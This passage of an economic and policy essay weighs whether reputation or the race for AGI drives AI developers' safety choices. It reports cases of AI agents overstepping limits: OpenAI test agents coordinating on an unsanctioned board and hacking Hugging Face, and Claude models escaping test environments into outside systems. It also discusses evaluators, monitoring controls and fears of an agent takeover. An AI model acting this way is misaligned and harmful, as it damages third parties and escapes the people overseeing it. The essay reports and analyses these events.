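Consumers reacted the other way. On 28 February, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as on the previous day, according to Sensor Tower (2026), a market research firm. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the same day. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026) reported that Claude had ranked 131st at the end of January, and that Anthropic's paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year. But Claude had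 already been in or near the top 20 for much of February, so the dispute can't explain the whole rise.

Business customers in general did not leave Anthropic either. In April, Anthropic led OpenAI for the first time in Ramp's data, with 34.4% of companies paying for its products and 32.3% paying for OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). By June, PitchBook (2026) counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts above $1 million a year, and estimated that existing customers as a group were spending at least 40% more than a year earlier. However, Ramp's data omit many of the largest companies, probably including most of the big defence contractors that had the strongest reason to leave.

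The figures suggest that Anthropic's refusal cost it much less than its executives feared and may even have paid for itself. They are weaker evidence that a reputation for careful testing helps a developer win. Many people who switched to Claude were taking sides in a political argument about surveillance and weapons, and might not react to news that a company had shortened its safety tests.

### After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

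The break-in of July 2026 is closer to the kind of exposure described in the condition. OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Because the break-in became public, q does not apply, and the case bears directly on how much a developer loses after exposure.

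OpenAI appears to have lost few business customers. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published accounts at the time, so outsiders had to rely on data such as Ramp's. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on Ramp's data, put Anthropic's share of the companies at almost 44% in July and OpenAI's at almost 40%. But OpenAI was growing faster in the third quarter, which began just before the news of the break-in.

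Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed this to the quality of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He thought Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had disappointed buyers because of its price and because regulators required Anthropic to keep users' data, which it did for 30 days. Mowshowitz also blamed Anthropic's weaker third quarter on model quality and data retention. Neither thought OpenAI's customers had left over the break-in.

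Buyers did not turn away from AI in general either. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by Ramp's customers reached a new peak in October, although it grew by only 1.65% that month.

OpenAI might have grown even faster without the break-in, and large companies may take more than a few months to change suppliers. But the result is far from the 40% loss of rent assumed in the running example. If exposure reduced a developer's rent by only 5% and didn't reduce its chance of winning, the break-even prize at h = 30% would fall from $333 billion to about $42 billion.

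The reaction was probably mild partly because the agents attacked an outside company, not OpenAI's customers. A bank has much more reason to drop an AI model that leaked the bank's records than to give up a better model because it harmed someone else. Some buyers may even have taken the attack as proof of the agents' skill.

Hugging Face, the victim, made fairly modest demands. Its chief executive asked OpenAI for the agents' complete activity records and $100 million of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). The chief executive chose not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

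A public interest law group sued OpenAI in late September, arguing that the company was responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California also sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

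These suits may matter more than customers' reactions. OpenAI could probably afford to pay damages without falling behind. But if a court restricted how it trained or tested agents, it could lose months of research, and the break-in would have lowered its chance of winning. That outcome is still uncertain, and courts are slow, so a developer that expected the race to AGI to be decided within a year or two might not give it much weight.

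### When officials resent the good name

A safety reputation can also turn officials against a developer. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its public positions on AI safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company warned that it might face investigations or enforcement that similar rivals would not, and worse treatment in government contracts. It also mentioned visa decisions for its staff, and unfavorable ones could offset some of the hiring advantage that Amodei describes. It still expected to keep speaking out.

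In August a federal district court ruled that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. The court noted that Anthropic had kept similar restrictions for two years while officials praised its work, and that the private negotiations had stayed respectful. It concluded from the record that the government had set out to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public.

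The court's finding that the publicity brought the punishment complicates the idea that reputation helps a developer win. A company can be careful in private, but it gets a reputation for care only if people hear about it. The law is still unsettled. Nolan reported that a divided panel of another federal court upheld the supply chain designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case.

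A safety reputation does not guarantee official permission. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a government order against Anthropic's newest models. One commentator expected the order to make OpenAI hesitate before its next release, but thought Anthropic had hurt itself most by fighting the government. Officials may have been reacting to the models' power rather than to Anthropic's views on safety.

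Hostility of this kind reduces e. Suppose a good name adds 4 points to a developer's chance of winning through staff and customers, but official hostility subtracts 2. If exposure would end both the good name and the hostility, it would lower the developer's chance by only 2 points. With q at 50%, the break-even prize is then $667 billion, whereas without the hostility no prize would be large enough.

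Officials' interest in a capable model can limit the damage, though. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after blacklisting it, and by August the government was discussing using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. Insiders told Axios in March that rivals might need months to match Claude for military use. But officials' need for the best model would also protect a leading developer that was careless about safety.

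### Looking careful and being careful

Customers and recruits reward a developer for the care they can see, so it can improve its reputation by publicising its concern about safety, without spending more time on tests that outsiders never hear about. The State of AI argues that warnings about existential risk have been a cheap way for Anthropic to distinguish itself from competitors.

Expert ratings and market success have diverged. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic's valuation rose by more than $900 billion after the first cut. Investors did not visibly penalise Anthropic for the lower scores, though they may not have known about them or may have thought them wrong.

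The Pentagon dispute shows how hard it is for the public to judge the substance of a developer's safety commitments. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the Pentagon had accepted limits in OpenAI's agreement similar to those Anthropic wanted, yet some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". Most people who deleted ChatGPT could not check who was right. Anthropic's own limits were purely contractual. It had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

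Still, Anthropic risked a lot of business by refusing, which a company that cared only about appearances would have been less likely to do. A public decision that costs a developer money is better evidence that it cares about safety than repeated warnings are. But most safety work happens out of public view, so it doesn't give developers a chance to provide this kind of evidence.

In the condition, a developer that gets better at looking careful lowers q, the chance of discovery. Suppose exposure would lower its chance of winning by 4 points. If the chance of discovery were 50%, no prize would make it cut corners. If good publicity and secrecy reduced that chance to 10%, a prize of $83 billion would be enough. The more a safety reputation helps a developer win, the more the developer gains by hiding a failure that would destroy that reputation.

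Outside evaluators could raise q again, but only if they are free to report what they find. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, with access like that of employees. However, Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish.

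## What have developers done when caution would have cost them time?

If developers care most about the prize for being first, we should expect their safety promises to weaken as rivals get closer and as transformative AI seems nearer. A developer that raises its estimate of h, the yearly chance of settlement, needs a smaller prize to justify cutting corners. If developers care most about their reputations, we should expect them to keep their promises even when this delays them by months.

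Public promises are useful evidence because everyone can see a company drop one, while outsiders may never hear about a skipped safety test. OpenAI has reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival does without them, and Anthropic has dropped a commitment to pause training. Both companies have still accepted less demanding forms of caution, such as outside evaluators and delayed releases.

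### OpenAI's promises

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

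In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A company that wanted the prize for itself would have no reason to keep this promise. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, so outsiders would struggle to prove that it had broken its word. Anthropic may already be near the threshold the charter suggests, which is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Its co-founder Jack Clark gives better-than-even odds that AI will train its own successor, though over a slightly longer period, and that is not quite the same as AGI. The two companies still compete for customers and computing power.

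OpenAI made another promise conditional in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would already have made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's own safeguards could prevent less of the harm. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and that loosening its safeguards would not add much to it, and that it would announce any adjustment and stay more protective than the rival.

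This reasoning is strongest for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little by refusing them. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, because a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's agents less likely to break into another company's systems, as they did at Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

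Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) published on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public goals "rather than being hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it publishes a report on its models' risks, and outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances.

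Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards that the most capable models would need might be impossible for one company to build. As an example, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND's finding that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

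According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post giving one insider's personal view, Anthropic had always reserved the right under its old policy to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the new policy left it free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, though it would have had that freedom without any policy. Writing about version 3.0 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was now relying on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself, and that it had already changed some of the old requirements when they became inconvenient.

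The timing fits the view that winning the race to AGI matters most. OpenAI was leading Epoch AI's capability index when Anthropic removed the commitment. Less than nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. An earlier version of the policy had tied stricter safeguards to a similar threshold, so under the old rules Anthropic might have had to stop training in November if those safeguards weren't ready.

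But a company worried about its reputation might have done the same. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". If it expected that it couldn't keep the promise, changing the promise early and explaining why would probably do less damage than breaking it later.

The change did little visible damage. Four days after Anthropic gave up its best-known safety commitment, consumers were flocking to Claude, partly because they admired the company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon dispute probably drew attention away from the change, so we can't tell how customers would have reacted to it alone. But if a developer can publicly drop such a promise and lose so little, concern for its reputation won't do much to make it keep the next one.

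### Delays that developers accepted

Developers have also accepted delays. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, Anthropic explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had begun to offer Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and taken most of the new consumer market. Nobody knows whether Anthropic could have won that market by moving first, but the delay may have been the most expensive precaution any AI developer has taken so far.

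OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and improving it before releasing it in March 2023. The delay cost OpenAI several months of sales, but no rival overtook GPT-4 for about a year after its release. OpenAI would have done some of the testing and improvement anyway, because it also made the model more useful.

Anthropic also kept a promise under its old policy in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons before it was sure that its models required them. It later described the cost to the company as reasonable. In April 2026 it restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. This meant giving up sales, though perhaps not many, since Anthropic was short of computing power and could use the capacity for other customers.

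Another interruption, this one to testing, followed a series of accidents. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and got into outside companies' systems without permission in four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes stricter practices for such tests and reports that the company has resumed those run by outside partners, but it doesn't estimate what the interruption cost.

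The largest recent delay is the pause in general releases that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had released new models only three weeks earlier, so by early December the pause had done it very little harm. The harm will grow if OpenAI or Google releases a better model during the pause. But Anthropic can still use unreleased models in its own research, so it may lose sales without falling behind in the race to build AGI.

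OpenAI instead delayed its public share sale. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Altman said on 12 September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This too cost less than it seemed to. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Basu also described a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Customers could see that the share sale was delayed, but they had no way of seeing how executives treated those warnings at the time.

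### The call to pace the frontier

Amodei made the most ambitious proposal for delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so. This did not mean halting training. He was worried by the acceleration of AI research and by the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those behind the attack, but more capable, might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

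Amodei proposed three steps, which he thought did not have to happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. This depended on Anthropic's rivals, and some of it needed government support.
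- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

By Berkowitz's account, the other leading companies agreed within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

Only the step involving evaluators came with an immediate commitment. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's evaluators were to get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This step doesn't slow a developer down much. Its main drawback for the developer is that outsiders are more likely to find out about cut corners, which matters most to a company that expects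 to cut some. Anthropic's acceptance is therefore modest evidence that it means to be careful, although it can still redact what the evaluators publish.

Amodei also wrote that American companies shouldn't slow by more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead and endanger national security. Chinese developers have been seven months behind on average since 2023, yet Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. On those figures, American companies could gain that much time only with China's agreement, or if export controls on chips lengthened their lead.

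In his second essay, in November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He proposed a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also described some actions Anthropic had already taken as first steps towards following those principles voluntarily.

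A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would accept evaluators but would not slow frontier development on its own. The November release pause went a little beyond that, because Anthropic paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But slowing a release is different from slowing research, which determines who reaches AGI first.

### The antitrust lawsuit

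Competitors who agree to slow down risk violating the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. Agreeing to improve products more slowly resembles a cartel's agreement to produce less, because customers pay the same price for a worse product. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

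Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September, six days after the essay appeared. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including those about the waiver. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described the alleged victims as paying subscribers who might lose out if AI improved more slowly. The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives made an agreement, and several people praising the same essay may not be enough to prove it.

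Felstead (2025) had already warned, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that fear of antitrust action might deter developers from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this was clearly beneficial. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, suggested that federal agencies could address the problem without a new law by announcing that they would weigh the benefits of honest safety research against any harm to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded also preferred this kind of guidance to a formal exemption.

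A joint pause is harder to protect from antitrust law than joint research. A later article on Lawfare called it the sharpest form of the antitrust problem and quoted a leading developer that expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. The law may prevent such a company from arranging this with its competitors. But it doesn't prevent any company from slowing down alone, so antitrust can explain only why developers haven't slowed down together.

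### The White House Accord

The companies' agreement with the US government asked much less of them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) described the four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

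1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as well as models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
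4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had until 31 December to form the internal teams and hire auditors, and that minimum standards for the internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards are settled.

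The accord created no new legal requirements, as Mascellino pointed out, though Trump called it "morally binding". The reported terms don't limit how fast a company may develop AI or require it to delay a model that fails an audit. The auditors report to the company's own board, so customers depend on what the company chooses to publish. The accord could still help if an auditor persuaded a board to fix a problem that executives had ignored. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

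### Are the proposals self-interested?

Critics from different political camps think calls for caution serve the companies making them. David Sacks, a former Trump official who still advises the president on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know their call for caution was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made a similar complaint about Amodei's calls for regulation, pointing to how much money he has at stake in AI.

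In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made the most detailed case. He thought Amodei sincerely believed in the danger but let his concern take "a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale. Karpf argued that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

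Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators could stay independent. The government requires banks to accept supervisors, but Anthropic invites its evaluators. He argued that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic's backers match staff pay, the evaluators will depend on the company they are supposed to watch. He compared the arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. METR provides some evidence against this. It takes no payment from AI companies and publicly questioned Anthropic's assessment of its own models, though it still depended on Anthropic for access.

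Both leading and trailing companies could support a joint slowdown out of self-interest. If everyone delays equally, the leader keeps its lead and sells its current models for longer. A trailing company might hope that a limit on speed would slow the leader more than itself. The companies also faced a political threat, with elections less than two months away and Senator Bernie Sanders pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on worse terms.

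A proposal can be both self-interested and good for the public. In most models of the race, a common limit makes everyone safer because no developer can gain by moving faster than the others. The proposer's self-interest is a better reason to question who should write and enforce the limit than to reject the limit itself.

### Why the refusal to slow alone fits several motives

A developer may refuse to slow down alone because it wants the prize, because it fears that a less careful company would win, or because it expects to lose ordinary business. It may also think its own restraint would achieve little. In Gan's model, one developer's slowdown reduces the danger only about a quarter as much as a common rule does.

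Ordinary business can be as strong a reason to avoid delay as the prize. Suppose a developer level with two rivals delays by a month. By Gan's formula, its chance of winning falls by about 1.6 percentage points. With a $1 trillion prize, and both h and the discount rate at 10%, this costs it about $8 billion today. Even with no prize, the delay would cost it the same amount if rivals took customers who would have brought in $800 million of profit a year forever. For Anthropic, $800 million is little more than 1% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

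The three motives lead to different conduct only in particular situations:

| Why it won't slow alone | If all its rivals verifiably slowed | If a careful rival took the lead | Holding back releases but not research |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the prize | Would slow | Would keep racing | Acceptable |
| It fears a careless winner | Would slow | Might slow or help the rival | Acceptable |
| It would lose ordinary business | Would slow | Would keep competing | Costly |

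Offers to slow down if everyone else does are therefore weak evidence of a developer's motives. OpenAI's charter promise is a better test, since only a developer that mainly feared a careless rival would win would want to keep it. Anthropic's November pause is some evidence against the idea that it refuses to slow research only to protect this year's sales. But the pause fits both of the other motives, as well as a concern for reputation, because customers notice the failures of released models most.

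The biggest voluntary delays have mostly come from companies that were ahead of their rivals. OpenAI held back GPT-4 when no rival had anything as good, and Anthropic paused its releases in November 2026 when it was ahead of OpenAI on Artificial Analysis's index. That February, when it was behind, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause training. These are only a few cases, but they match the result in *Racing to the Precipice* that a leader takes more care when its lead is larger.

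Developers' sacrifices for safety have mostly been money, publicity and a few months of sales, and they have left limits on research to agreements or laws that don't yet exist. This record is evidence against the strongest version of the prize view, in which developers would give up nothing for safety. It is also evidence against relying on reputation when caution might make a developer lose its place among the leaders. A developer could provide much stronger evidence of caution by slowing its own research for several months while close rivals carried on, and letting outside evaluators confirm the slowdown.
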